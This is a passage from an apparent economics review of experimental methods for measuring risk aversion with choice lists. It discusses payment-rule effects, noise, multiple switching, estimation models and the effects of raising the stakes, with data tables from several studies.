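*Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking* (Freeman and Mayraz, 2018) reports a larger experiment designed to separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of the other rows. Its 1,560 online participants chose between a sure $1 and some chance of $1.40. The list had seven rows, with chances from 70 to 100 percent in steps of 5 points. For some participants, the computer drew the paid row afterwards. Others filled in the same list but knew from the start that only the 85 percent row would count. Further groups of about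 120 people each saw a single row. The table gives the percentage who gambled.

| Chance of $1.40 | Row alone | List, random row paid | List, 85% row paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53 | 76 | 77 |
| 90% | 42 | 65 | 69 |
| 85% | 23 | 41 | 35 |
| 80% | 23 | 28 | 25 |
| 75% | 14 | 16 | 15 |

In the 85 percent row, people in the last column had the same money at stake as people who saw that row alone, but 35 percent of the first group gambled, compared with 23 percent of the second (p = 0.013). Random payment cannot explain this difference, because neither group faced it. Paying a random row instead of a known one raised the share by another 6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). So about two thirds of the 18-point gap remained when the payment was the same.

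Payment could still explain anywhere from none to most of the gap, because a rough 95 percent confidence interval for its contribution runs from about −1 to 13 points. Participants' clicks are further evidence that presentation contributes. Among those who knew that the 85 percent row would count, 23 percent answered it first, and only 25 percent of these people gambled in it. Of those who began elsewhere in the list, 39 percent gambled in it, almost as many as under random payment. People chose where to start, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but they took similar risks in the remaining rows and rated their own risk tolerance about equally.

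The effect on r is sizeable. A person who is indifferent between $1 and an 85 percent chance of $1.40 has an r of about 0.52. For chances of 90 and 95 percent, r is about 0.69 and 0.85. The median r would therefore be roughly 0.8 among people who saw a single row and roughly 0.6 among those who saw the randomly paid list.

A pull towards the middle does not explain the results. The 85 percent row was itself in the middle, and such a pull would have made people more cautious in the 80 and 75 percent rows, where the list had little effect. Reversing the rows or shuffling them on the same screen made no significant difference. As in the earlier experiment, the list made little difference when both options were risky. 55 percent of people chose a 34 percent chance of $1.40 over a 40 percent chance of $1 when the choice appeared alone, and 51 percent did when it appeared in a list.

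Experiments outside price lists also give reason to doubt that many people merge all their choices into a single gamble. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) studied connected decisions about investing, sharing money and shopping. They classified 74 percent of participants as making the decisions one by one and 13 percent as making them jointly.

Freeman and Mayraz suggest that people use a list to work out what they want. Suppose Ruth is unsure whether the coin toss is worth $18 or $22 to her. If someone offers her $20 instead, she cautiously goes by the lower figure and takes the money. Working through a list might convince her that $18 is too low, and then she prefers the toss. Since she already knows what $20 is worth, further thought can only raise the value she puts on the toss. When both options are risky, thinking may raise the value of either one, so there is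 no reason to expect choices to shift in a particular direction.

They built this theory after seeing the data, and they propose a test in which participants would make a single choice, fill in a list, and then make the first choice again. If people learn about their preferences from the list, they should be more willing to gamble the second time. The theory also implies that people should take long shots, such as a small chance of a large prize, more often in a list than in a single choice.

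### Shuffled rows on separate screens

*Separated decisions* (Brown and Healy, 2018) reports clearer evidence that the payment method affects answers. The study compared answers to row 14 of a twenty-row list, a choice between a coin toss paying $10 or $5 and a 70 percent chance of $15. One group knew that only row 14 would count for payment, while another filled in the same list under random-row payment. Each treatment had between 60 and 63 participants. The two groups' answers differed significantly (p = 0.041).

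The riskier option improved from row to row, and people switched to it later under random payment, which made them look more cautious. People who knew that row 14 would count looked less cautious if they also saw the other rows, though this difference was not quite significant. The two effects almost cancelled out, so comparing the usual randomly paid list with a lone choice would have missed both.

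Healy does not expect the two effects to cancel in general. In Freeman and Mayraz's experiment, random payment made people slightly less cautious, if it had any effect, so the two effects would have added to each other. The results may differ because neither option was certain in Brown and Healy's row 14. Researchers have no standard correction for these effects.

Brown and Healy then showed the twenty rows one at a time, on separate screens and in random order. In a first attempt, on paper, participants neglected the rows that did not count, so the experimenters moved to computers that required an answer to every row. With this format, knowing that row 14 would count no longer made a significant difference. Brown and Healy conclude that separating the rows restores the incentive to answer truthfully. But with about 60 people per group, an experiment like this would miss a true difference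 of 20 points roughly four times in ten.

The repair makes people contradict themselves more often, because they cannot see the whole list. Someone might accept the gamble in row 14 and then turn down the better gamble in row 15. Brown and Healy argue that the contradictions must be part of people's preferences, since the payment rule now rewards truthful answers, and Healy says that ordinary lists create "false consistency". Their argument goes further than the evidence, because a person with steady preferences who sometimes makes mistakes would also produce contradictions. Whatever the cause, a researcher cannot read a single certainty equivalent from such answers. Eckel and colleagues gave shuffled lists to working poor participants in 2005 and came to regard shuffling as a bad idea for this reason.

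Brown and Healy's result probably depended on more than shuffling the rows. Showing each row on a separate screen may have mattered more, though they did not test the two changes individually. When Freeman and Mayraz shuffled the rows on one screen, 44 percent of people gambled in the 85 percent row under random payment, even further from the 23 percent who gambled when given that row alone. About 14 percent switched back and forth, compared with 3 percent in the ordered lists. Harrison and Swarthout did show one choice per screen, but isolation still failed.

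### The same people under both payment rules

Calford and Chakraborty observed the same people under both payment rules without inviting them to revise an answer. Their 1,003 online participants made 24 choices, one at a time, and then a final choice that repeated an earlier question. They were not told that it was a repeat. Just before the final choice, about half of them learned that it alone would determine their payment.

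The repeated question was one of four. In the table, the first column of figures is for people who saw the question for the second time among the 24 choices, and the second is for the 517 people whose final choice was the only one that paid. The figures show the percentage who chose the safer option for the lotteries and the percentage who answered correctly for the pictures.

| Question | Random payment | Only this choice paid |
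|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure, or an 80% chance of $7 | 82 | 84 |
| A 25% chance of receiving the option chosen from the pair above | 74 | 69 |
| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | 54 | 75 |
| Which of two pictures has more black dots? | 61 | 84 |

The differences in the last two rows are statistically significant, and those in the first two are not. Here random payment changed a choice between two risky options but not the choice with a sure payoff, which is almost the reverse of what Freeman and colleagues found.

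Differences in effort may explain this. Each of the 24 choices had only a 1 in 48 chance of counting, and people spent a median of 20 seconds on the dots, compared with 57 seconds when the answer was sure to count. Calford and Chakraborty also found that among people who knew their final choice would earn them nothing, only 49 percent got the dots right and 45 percent took the safer option in the third row, both close to the 50 percent expected from random choice. But 82 percent still chose the safe $5 over the gamble. Most people seem to find that choice easy enough to make with little or no incentive.

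These results do not conflict with Freeman and Mayraz's. The choice between $5 and an 80 percent chance of $7 has five times the payoffs of a row in their list, $1 or an 80 percent chance of $1.40, and they also found no significant difference in that row. Calford and Chakraborty's participants never saw a list, so the experiment shows how random payment affects separate questions but not what happens when all the rows are on one screen.

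Another 490 people answered one of the four questions and nothing else. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who were paid only for their final choice, although in the third row of the table 64 percent of them took the safer option, compared with 75 percent of the other group (p = 0.06).

Some people changed their answers even when the average stayed the same. Of the 140 people whose only paid choice was between $5 and the gamble, 24 answered differently than they had earlier. Eleven became more cautious and thirteen less. Among other participants, who answered this question twice under random payment, about a tenth also changed their answer.

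### How noise can imitate a change in preferences

If people answer with some randomness, a lone choice and a list can give different results even when preferences are stable. Suppose the coin toss is always worth $20 to Ruth, but she misjudges its value by a random amount. Her errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in a lone choice and $2 in a list. Offered $22 instead of the toss, she takes the money 69 percent of the time in the lone choice and 84 percent of the time in the list. Offered $18, she takes it 31 percent of the time in the lone choice and 16 percent in the list. An experimenter who tested only $22 would conclude that lists make her more cautious, while one who tested only $18 would conclude that they make her less cautious.

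O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out how large such differences can be in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They compare choices with valuations, and they count both price lists and stated prices as valuations. If errors in either direction are equally likely, noise moves Ruth's answers closer to an even split but never past it. The same holds for a group if people's valuations are spread evenly around the average and are unrelated to the size of their errors. The share of people who take the safe option should then be above one half in both formats or below one half in both.

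By this standard, the gap that Freeman and colleagues found in row 11 is compatible with stable preferences. When people answered the row alone, 77 percent chose the sure $3, and 55 percent chose it in the list, both more than half. Noise is a less convincing explanation for Freeman and Mayraz's results. In their 90 percent row, 58 percent took the sure $1 when they answered the row alone, but only 35 percent did in the randomly paid list. Noise could explain this only if at least one of the assumptions about evenly spread errors and preferences is wrong.

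O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their tests to two datasets. The first contains 323 comparisons from earlier research, of which nine are between price lists and single choices and 314 come from studies of preference reversals. The second contains 424 comparisons from two studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and filled in price lists.

| Result | 323 comparisons | 424 comparisons |
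|---|---|---|
| People look more cautious in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| Significantly so | 56% | 56% |
| Outside the range that noise allows, under the strictest assumptions | 45% | 23% |
| Significantly outside that range | 20% | 12% |
| Significantly outside the range when errors only have to be symmetric | 3% | 0% |

By the usual test, more than half of the comparisons show that people are more cautious in choices. If noise is allowed to differ between the formats, stable preferences cannot be ruled out in 80 to 90 percent of cases, even under the strictest assumptions. But O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that these tests have little statistical power, so this result does not show that preferences are stable.

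The second collection allows a sharper test because it links each person's choices with their valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the data into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and several choices between the same lottery and different amounts. They estimated the average preference in each format, assuming that preferences and errors both follow bell curves. The averages differed significantly in 65 groupings by one statistical method and 69 by another. Choices showed more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the groupings and less in the other half.

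Within that even split, the direction of the difference depended on the type of comparison. When people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, as in a sure-payoff list, they tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations, by about $2 of expected value on average. When the lottery had three outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in valuations. Comparisons between two risky lotteries showed no consistent direction. The older finding therefore still holds for the kind of decision that matters most here. The estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is doubtful because the valuations were noticeably lopsided. The choices were also part of a longer experiment, so the difference is between two formats, not between a list and a person's only decision.

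### Does the lone choice deserve to be the standard?

Freeman and colleagues call a single choice the "gold standard" for revealing preferences because someone who makes only one choice, and is sure to receive what they pick, can never gain by choosing the option they like less. This is true even if their preferences violate the independence axiom, and no list offers the same guarantee.

However, a good incentive does not ensure a well-considered answer. If Freeman and Mayraz are right, people who face a single choice choose cautiously because they have not yet worked out what the lottery is worth to them, and a list brings them closer to their real preferences. Single choices also seem to be noisier. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that answers varied about twice as much in choices as in valuations, and if preferences are the same in both formats, the extra variation must be error. They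 see no clear evidence that either method is less biased and recommend collecting both kinds of data.

Whether single choices or lists are the better measure may depend on whose decisions the researcher wants to predict. Freeman and Mayraz suggest that single choices better predict the decisions of inexperienced people, who have had no chance to learn what they want, and that lists better predict those of experienced people. For example, someone deciding for the first time whether to insure a phone is much like a participant who sees one row, while a trader who weighs similar risks every day has already made many of the comparisons in a list.

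The evidence on sure-payoff lists is still indirect. Freeman and colleagues kept the sure amount fixed and varied the probability, as did Freeman and Mayraz, and Brown and Healy's row 14 had no sure amount. The first two experiments suggest that a sure-payoff list will give a somewhat lower r than choices presented alone, but the size of the difference could change with the range of the list and the lottery.

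Freeman and colleagues advise experimenters to check whether their list changes people's answers by giving a separate group one row as its only choice. Many people should be close to switching at that row, since Freeman and Mayraz found large differences for the better gambles and almost none for the worst. A researcher needs a little over 100 people in each group to detect a gap of 18 points reliably. The check measures only the average shift, so it cannot correct any one person's coefficient.

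## How is the coefficient estimated when answers are inconsistent or noisy?

Someone who chooses $18 over the coin toss but then chooses the coin toss over $20 has no single switching point, so the indifference equation gives no range for their r. A researcher can apply a fixed rule, such as excluding that person, or assume that everyone makes some mistakes and estimate r from all the rows at once. This assumption also matters for people who switch only once, because their answers can contain mistakes too.

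### Why people switch back and forth

In Holt and Laury's first task with real payments, 28 of 212 people, or 13 percent, switched more than once. Conte, Moffatt and Riddel (2026), in *The Multivariate Heterogeneous Preference estimator for Switching Multiple Price List data*, put the usual rate in laboratory experiments at 5 to 10 percent. The rate depends a good deal on how experimenters explain and present the list.

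Bruner (2011) read participants a script stressing that only one decision would determine their earnings. Multiple switching fell from 13.3 to 2.3 percent in one format and from 25.8 to 6.7 percent in another. Perhaps some participants had thought they were choosing a mix of safe and risky options, which would make sense if every row paid. *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List* (Yu, Zhang and Zuo, 2021) also finds evidence that participants misunderstand the task, and their "nudge" made multiple switching less common.

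*Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion* (Vieider, 2016) reports that in an experiment in rural India, under 0.5 percent of villagers switched more than once when they chose for real money, compared with nearly 10 percent when the choices were hypothetical. But the interviewers also explained the real choices in more detail, laying out the money beside coloured balls that showed the probabilities, so the difference may not be due to the payment.

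Andersen and colleagues favour indifference as the explanation for contradictory answers. Indifference should produce contradictions only near the certainty equivalent, so a person who accepts $12 and later turns down $30 is probably confused. Jack and colleagues, who study what people will pay for products, treat multiple switching as a sign of high error rates.

A low rate of multiple switching does not show that people answer accurately. In Brown and Healy's experiment, the rate was 5 percent when the rows appeared in order on one screen and 32.8 percent when they were shuffled and shown on separate screens. Conte and colleagues conclude that the ordered table nudges people towards a single switch.

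### One set of answers, several coefficients

Suppose Maya fills in a ten-row list with the same coin toss as Ruth's, which pays $40 or $10. The last column gives the r of a person who is indifferent in that row.

| Row | Sure amount | Maya's choice | r at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | Coin toss | 4.77 |
| 2 | $14 | Coin toss | 2.84 |
| 3 | $16 | Coin toss | 2.00 |
| 4 | $18 | Sure amount | 1.45 |
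| 5 | $20 | Coin toss | 1.00 |
| 6 | $22 | Coin toss | 0.60 |
| 7 | $24 | Sure amount | 0.20 |
| 8 | $26 | Sure amount | −0.21 |
| 9 | $28 | Sure amount | −0.68 |
| 10 | $30 | Sure amount | −1.26 |

Her r depends on the rule that the researcher applies.

| Rule | Certainty equivalent | Range of r |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Maya out | none | none |
| Count her five tosses as if they came first | $20 to $22 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
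| Widen the interval to cover all her switches | $16 to $24 | 0.20 to 2.00 |
| Allow one switch, at the first amount she accepts | $16 to $18 | 1.45 to 2.00 |
| Allow one switch, after the last toss she takes | $22 to $24 | 0.20 to 0.60 |

Excluding subjects who switch more than once is harmless only if they resemble the other subjects. Holt and Laury estimated their model with and without these multiple switchers and got different results. Conte and colleagues take this as a sign that multiple switchers are not a random subset and that excluding them therefore biases the estimates.

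Counting keeps Maya in the data but assigns her an interval where she never switched from the toss to the money. If her choice of $18 was a slip and the other nine answers are right, her certainty equivalent is between $22 and $24, and counting makes her look more risk averse than she is. To defend the count, the researcher has to assume that she made two offsetting mistakes, in rows 4 and 6.

Researchers can use the widened interval without deciding which answers were mistakes. Conte and colleagues recommend it when only a small share of people switch more than once, though it makes the estimates less precise. Maya's widened interval runs from near risk neutrality to strong risk aversion.

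Forcing a single switch keeps inconsistent answers from appearing. But nobody can know which of the two single switches in the table Maya would have picked, and their ranges for r do not overlap. An interviewer who stopped at the first amount she accepted, as the German interviewers did, would have recorded an r of at least 1.45. Conte and colleagues still favour lists that ask for one switching point, arguing that the two kinds of list are essentially the same for the 90 percent or more of people who would switch once anyway.

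### Estimating r from every row

The alternative is a model in which people usually pick the option they prefer but sometimes do not. Let D be the utility of the toss minus the utility of the sure amount s:

D = ½u(40) + ½u(10) − u(s).

A common choice, the logit model, makes the probability of taking the toss

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD)).

When D is zero, P is one half, and P rises towards 1 as the toss becomes better than the money. The parameter λ is the precision of the choices, so a lower λ means more noise. At λ = 0, a person chooses at random in every row, and when λ is very large, they almost always pick the better option.

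With r = 1, utility is logarithmic and the toss has an expected utility of ln 20, so the formula simplifies to P = 1/(1 + (s/20)^λ). The table shows P for five of Maya's rows with λ = 10.

| Sure amount | Probability of the toss | Maya's choice | Probability of her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 0.90 | Coin toss | 0.90 |
| $18 | 0.74 | Sure amount | 0.26 |
| $20 | 0.50 | Coin toss | 0.50 |
| $22 | 0.28 | Coin toss | 0.28 |
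| $24 | 0.14 | Sure amount | 0.86 |

The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to her whole set of answers. If mistakes in different rows are independent, it is

L(r, λ) = (product of P over the rows where she took the toss) × (product of 1 − P over the rows where she took the money).

For all ten rows, L(1, 10) is about 0.024. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the r and λ that maximize L. In practice, a computer adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because products of many small numbers become too small for it to store accurately.

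Maya's answers are most likely with r = 0.83 and λ = 5.4, where L is 0.026. With r fixed at 0, the best λ gives an L of only 0.008, so her answers suggest risk aversion. But with only ten answers, the standard error of r is nearly 0.5, and a risk-neutral person could still have given these answers. Researchers therefore usually multiply many people's likelihoods together and estimate an average r, or let r depend on characteristics such as age.

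This method works poorly for people who never contradict themselves. Suppose Maya had chosen the toss up to $20 and the money from $22 on. Every r between 0.60 and 1.00 would then predict all ten answers, and L would approach 1 as λ grew without limit. Her answers would contain no information about noise. Conte and colleagues point out that the same is true of any list that allows only one switch. The ten answers on such a list are a single decision about where to switch, so treating them as ten independent choices overstates the evidence.

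### Interval regression

For single switches, Conte and colleagues regard interval regression as the appropriate method. It assumes that each person has a fixed r and answers without error, while r varies between people, usually along a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. If a person's switch puts r between a and b, the probability of that switch is

Φ((b − m)/σ) − Φ((a − m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The computer looks for the m and σ that make everyone's switches most likely.

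For example, with m = 0.5 and σ = 1, a switch between $20 and $22 has a probability of 0.15. Someone who takes the toss in all ten rows has an r below −1.26, which has a probability of 0.04. Open-ended ranges therefore don't need the invented midpoint that ordinary regression on midpoints requires. Conte and colleagues note that such regression also gives inconsistent estimates, meaning that the error does not vanish even in very large samples. Maya's widened interval from 0.20 to 2.00 also fits into the formula. It has a probability of 0.55, and because it is so wide, her answers have little influence on m.

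If one person switches at $18 and another at $24, interval regression attributes the whole difference to a difference in r, while a logit model with one r for everyone attributes it to noise. Researchers cannot tell which is right from data with one switch per person. To separate noise from real differences between people, they have to give each person several lists or let them make inconsistent choices.

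### When higher risk aversion predicts more gambling

Because the logit model adds noise to utilities, it can predict that a more risk-averse person is more likely to take a gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for sure and a lottery that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A person with an r of about 0.19 is indifferent, and anyone more risk averse prefers the $5, so the chance of taking the lottery should fall steadily as r rises. The third column gives the logit model's predictions with λ = 1.

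| r | Utility of the lottery minus utility of $5 | Chance of gambling, noise in utility | Chance of gambling, noise in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | 12% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% | 1% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% | under 0.1% |

Beyond r = 0.75, the model predicts that more risk-averse people gamble more often. It predicts that people with r = 5 choose almost at random, although they should find the choice easy. This happens because, under the CRRA formula, the marginal utility of money is 1 for someone who has $1, whatever their r. As r rises, each dollar above the first adds less utility, so the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 move closer together and the same amount of noise has more influence on the choice.

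As a result, r may not be identified, because different values can fit the data equally well. If a person gambles a third of the time, their r could be 2 or about 0.32. For someone who always takes the $5, the best-fitting r at any fixed λ is 0.75, however risk averse they really are.

The turning point also depends on the unit of money. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that multiplying the payoffs brings the turning point closer to the r at which a person is indifferent. Entering this example's payoffs in cents lowers the turning point from 0.75 to about 1/3. In the Danish version of the Holt–Laury list, where payoffs in kroner run into the thousands, the turning point in the even-odds row is 0.29, well below the average r in that sample.

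Their repair moves the noise from the utilities to r itself. Each time a person chooses, they act on r plus a random error. They take the lottery if the result is below r*, the value at which someone is indifferent, so

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(r* − r))).

A higher r always lowers this probability, as the last column of the table shows for λ = 2.5. Because the error changes only r, a person always ranks the options as some CRRA utility function would. No value of r explains taking a sure €5 over a lottery that pays at least €5, so a single such answer in a check row would make the likelihood zero. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a tremble, a small probability that a person picks the opposite of what they prefer.

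For the answers from the Danish experiment, the model with noise in utility gave an average r of 0.66, and the model with noise in r gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively.

Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, object that a lower estimate is not necessarily biased, since the true r is unknown and the parameter has a different meaning in each model. They used the Danish lists and estimates to generate 1,000 artificial datasets from each model. Fitting each model to its own data recovered the true r, which was 0.66 for the model with noise in utility and 0.75 for the model with noise in r. The estimates were wrong only when a model was fitted to data from the other model.

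The odd curve need not prevent estimation. Whatever λ is, the logit model predicts an even split at the certainty equivalent, so a list with rows on both sides of that amount can determine r even when a single row cannot. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, add that changing the scale of the utilities does no harm if the researcher estimates λ together with r, because λ adjusts. They find that imposing one level of noise on tasks with different scales may cause distortions.

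A similar problem arises when the researcher uses one λ for people with very different attitudes to risk. With noise in utility, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated r at 1.03 for the more risk-averse half of the Danes, but at only 0.69 when they fixed λ at its value for the full sample. With noise in r, the same change moved the estimate only from 1.23 to 1.27. Conte and Hey's simulations do not test this, because all their artificial participants have the same parameters. Noise in r is therefore the safer assumption for comparing people who differ widely in risk aversion, unless the researcher can estimate λ separately for each group.

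In *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (2014), Apesteguia and Ballester prove that sure-payoff lists also avoid the problem if the noise applies to the difference between the lottery's certainty equivalent and the sure amount. As r rises, the certainty equivalent falls while the sure amount stays the same, so the chance of choosing the lottery falls too. Their proof does not extend to choices between two lotteries, such as those in the Holt–Laury list.

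The choice of model hardly changes Maya's estimated r, which is 0.83 with noise in utility, 0.80 with noise in dollars and 0.85 with noise in r. The estimates are close because her answers fall on both sides of her certainty equivalent and her risk aversion is moderate. They would differ more for someone who took the money in nearly every row.

### Noise that looks like a preference

Suppose a person chooses at random, with equal probability, between the toss and the sure amount in each of Maya's ten rows. On average they take the toss five times, and a researcher who counts the tosses would conclude that their r is between 0.60 and 1.00. They appear risk averse because the risk-neutral switch, between $24 and $26, comes below the middle of the list. Different sure amounts would make the same person appear to have a different attitude to risk.

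| Sure amounts, in steps of $2 | Switch implied by five tosses | Apparent r |
|---|---|---|
| $12 to $30 | $20 to $22 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| $16 to $34 | $24 to $26 | −0.21 to 0.20 |
| $20 to $38 | $28 to $30 | −1.26 to −0.68 |

Vieider used this logic to re-examine a result from Afghanistan. Callen and colleagues had found that people there were much more risk averse when one option was certain, and concluded that people have a special preference for certainty. But 69 percent of their participants switched in the same row of two lists, although that row implied very different attitudes to risk in each. Vieider suspected that many of them had switched at random or near the middle of each list.

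To test this, Vieider gave 865 villagers in India three lists for real money. In every list, one option was a chance of winning 450 rupees, about two days' wages for a male farm labourer, and the chance rose from row to row. The lists differed only in the other option. The last column gives the r that corresponds to the average answer.

| Alternative to the chance of 450 rupees | Chance at which a risk-neutral person switches | Implied r |
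|---|---|---|
| Even odds of 450 or 150 rupees | 2/3 | about 0 |
| 150 rupees for sure | 1/3 | 0.42 |
| Even odds of 150 rupees or nothing | 1/6 | 0.69 |

The first two lists reproduced the Afghan pattern. Vieider designed the last one so that the two explanations would lead to opposite predictions. Its alternative is risky, so villagers who prefer certainty should appear less risk averse than in the list with 150 rupees for sure. But its risk-neutral row comes very early, so villagers who switch at random or near the middle should appear more risk averse, which is what Vieider found. The villagers were not simply choosing at random, since their average switching point moved a long way from list to list, but it moved less than it would have for people with a stable r.

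Noise did not explain all of the results. Vieider also built lists with the risk-neutral row in the middle, where random switching should make people look risk neutral. When the sure amount varied, people valued an even chance of 450 rupees at about 215, close to the average payoff of 225. When Vieider then offered each person roughly that amount and varied the chance of winning, they required a 62 percent chance on average to give up the sure amount, instead of about 50 percent. Vieider attributes this to the fixed sure amount becoming a reference point, which makes winning nothing feel like a loss. This is a reason to prefer lists that vary the sure amount.

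Noise can also distort comparisons between groups when one group answers more carelessly than another. If the sure amount rises from row to row, a risk-neutral row late in the list makes the careless group look more risk averse than it is, and an early one makes it look less so. If the chance of winning rises instead, the effects are reversed. Vieider cites an experiment by Andersson and colleagues in which the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion changed sign with the design of the list. The German list of sure amounts has a late risk-neutral row, so careless answers there look like risk aversion. Putting the risk-neutral row in the middle removes most of this bias, but it also pulls careless people's estimated r towards zero, which hides real risk aversion.

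### Does practice help?

If confusion causes much of the noise, practice might reduce it. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students in Bari complete two risk tasks, both before and after 24 unpaid rounds in which they rolled dice and wrote down what they would have earned. One task was a paired-lottery list with ten or twenty rows, and the other was a single choice from a menu of gambles, similar to Binswanger's.

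| Task | Students who changed their answer | Rank correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| List with 10 rows | 15 of 42 | 0.69 |
| List with 20 rows | 26 of 39 | 0.73 |
| Menu with 5 or 6 gambles (two versions) | 44 of 88 | 0.34 and 0.37 |

Caferra and colleagues conclude that practice changed behaviour more in the price lists, particularly the longer one. Their figures only partly support this. Students changed their answers most often in the twenty-row list, but its finer steps also detect smaller changes of mind. They changed their answers least often in the ten-row list, and the ranking of students was more stable in both lists than in the menus. The average number of safe choices did not shift significantly in either list.

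The students' errors in recording dice rolls are more informative. Students who made more of these errors during practice made more safe choices in the price lists afterwards, even after Caferra and colleagues controlled for their initial answers. The menus showed no such relationship. This fits the idea that poor understanding affects answers to a list, though students who record dice rolls carelessly may differ in other ways. No group repeated the tasks without practising, so some of the changes may have occurred because people answer inconsistently when asked the same questions twice.

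## Is relative risk aversion constant, and is it what the list captures?

The calculations so far have assumed that a person's r is the same whatever the size of the prizes and that, apart from noise, their switching point reflects only the curvature of their utility function. Economists have tested both assumptions, and neither holds exactly.

### Raising the stakes

Holt and Laury tested the first assumption by multiplying the prizes in their list by 20, 50 and 90. At 90 times the original stakes, the safer lottery paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. Under CRRA, this should not change anyone's choices, because the common factor cancels out of every comparison.

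Participants began with the original small prizes. Most then made the same ten choices for large hypothetical prizes, next for large real ones, and finally for the small prizes again. In the 20× sessions, some people did only one of the two large tasks. Before the large real task, participants had to give up their winnings from the first task so that these would not affect their choices, and nobody refused. The table gives the average number of safe choices.

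| Stakes | People | Small prizes, first time | Large hypothetical prizes | Large real prizes | Small prizes, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 175 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50× | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90× | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

People became more cautious each time the real prizes were raised. Of the 150 people who faced the 20× real prizes, 84 made more safe choices than they had with small prizes and only 20 made fewer. Raising hypothetical prizes had almost no effect, so a researcher who used only those would have concluded that CRRA was correct. Among the 93 people who faced both kinds of 20× prizes, 44 were more cautious when the money was real and 7 were less cautious.

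Greater care could explain part of the rise. Careless answers pull the average towards five safe choices, and people may be more careful when they can win $346.50. But about 6.6 percent of answers in the last small-prize task involved switching back to the safer lottery, compared with 5.5 percent at the two highest stakes, so any change in care was probably small.

### A utility function for every stake

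Holt and Laury looked for a utility function that would fit all four levels of stakes. One alternative to CRRA is constant absolute risk aversion, with u(x) = −e^(−ax), in which a person's attitude to a gamble depends on the dollar amounts at risk. With this function, multiplying the prizes by 20 has the same effect as multiplying a by 20. With a = 0.2, it predicts five safe choices for the small prizes, which is about right, but nine for the 20× prizes, where subjects made an average of 6.0.

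The "power-expo" function lies between the two:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−a·x^(1−r)))/a.

The power-expo utility function becomes the CRRA function as a approaches zero and the constant absolute risk aversion function when r is zero. Its relative risk aversion is r + a(1−r)x^(1−r), which grows with the payoff x when a is positive and r is between 0 and 1. Holt and Laury estimated r at 0.269 and a at 0.029, along with a third parameter for noise. The predictions below leave out the noise.

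| Stakes | Higher prize of the safer lottery | Relative risk aversion at that prize | Safe choices predicted | Average observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $2 | 0.30 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 20× | $40 | 0.58 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 50× | $100 | 0.88 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 90× | $180 | 1.21 | 7 | 7.2 |

The model fits well for so few parameters, but its estimates should not be extrapolated far beyond the prizes in the experiment. At $10,000 they imply a relative risk aversion of about 18. A person with this utility function would value an even chance of $10,000 or $5,000 at only about $5,330.

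### The dispute over order

Everyone in the 2002 experiment faced the large real prizes after the small ones. In a comment on the article, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that experience with the list might have made people more cautious regardless of the stakes. They offered 123 students in South Carolina the small prizes and then prizes ten times as large, and offered another 55 students only the large prizes.

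The first group averaged 5.3 safe choices for the small prizes and 6.4 for the large ones. Those who saw only the large prizes averaged 6.0. After controlling for the students' characteristics, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues estimated an average r of 0.37 for the small prizes, 0.57 for the large prizes alone and 0.74 for the large prizes after the small ones. By these estimates, the higher stakes account for a little over half of the apparent increase in r.

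Holt and Laury replied in the same year with new data from 216 students in Virginia. Most completed just one list, so order could not affect their choices. They made an average of 5.7 safe choices for small real prizes and 6.7 for prizes 20 times as large (p < 0.01). With hypothetical prizes, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. Another group did both real tasks in order, and its average also rose by one, from 6.1 to 7.1. The evidence for an order effect is therefore mixed, but both teams found that people were more cautious at higher real stakes.

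Smaller increases have given less consistent results. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* reports that multiplying the stakes by five raised risk aversion on the Holt–Laury list but not on the paper's own alternative list. Drichoutis and Lusk found that a fivefold increase made little difference on the Holt–Laury list but a larger difference on a list of their own.

A single CRRA coefficient therefore can't describe choices across all stakes, but it may still be adequate over a narrow range. Since r rises only from 0.37 to 0.57 when prizes are ten times as large, an r measured with prizes of $20 should be roughly right for prizes of $40. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues likewise think economists can often keep using CRRA as a local approximation in auction theory. But an r measured with small prizes will probably understate how cautious people are when hundreds of dollars are at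 stake.

### Small bets and large fortunes

About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants were risk averse even when no prize exceeded $4. In 2000 Matthew Rabin argued that expected utility theory cannot plausibly explain such caution, because a utility curve that bends enough to matter for a few dollars would imply absurd risk aversion over thousands.

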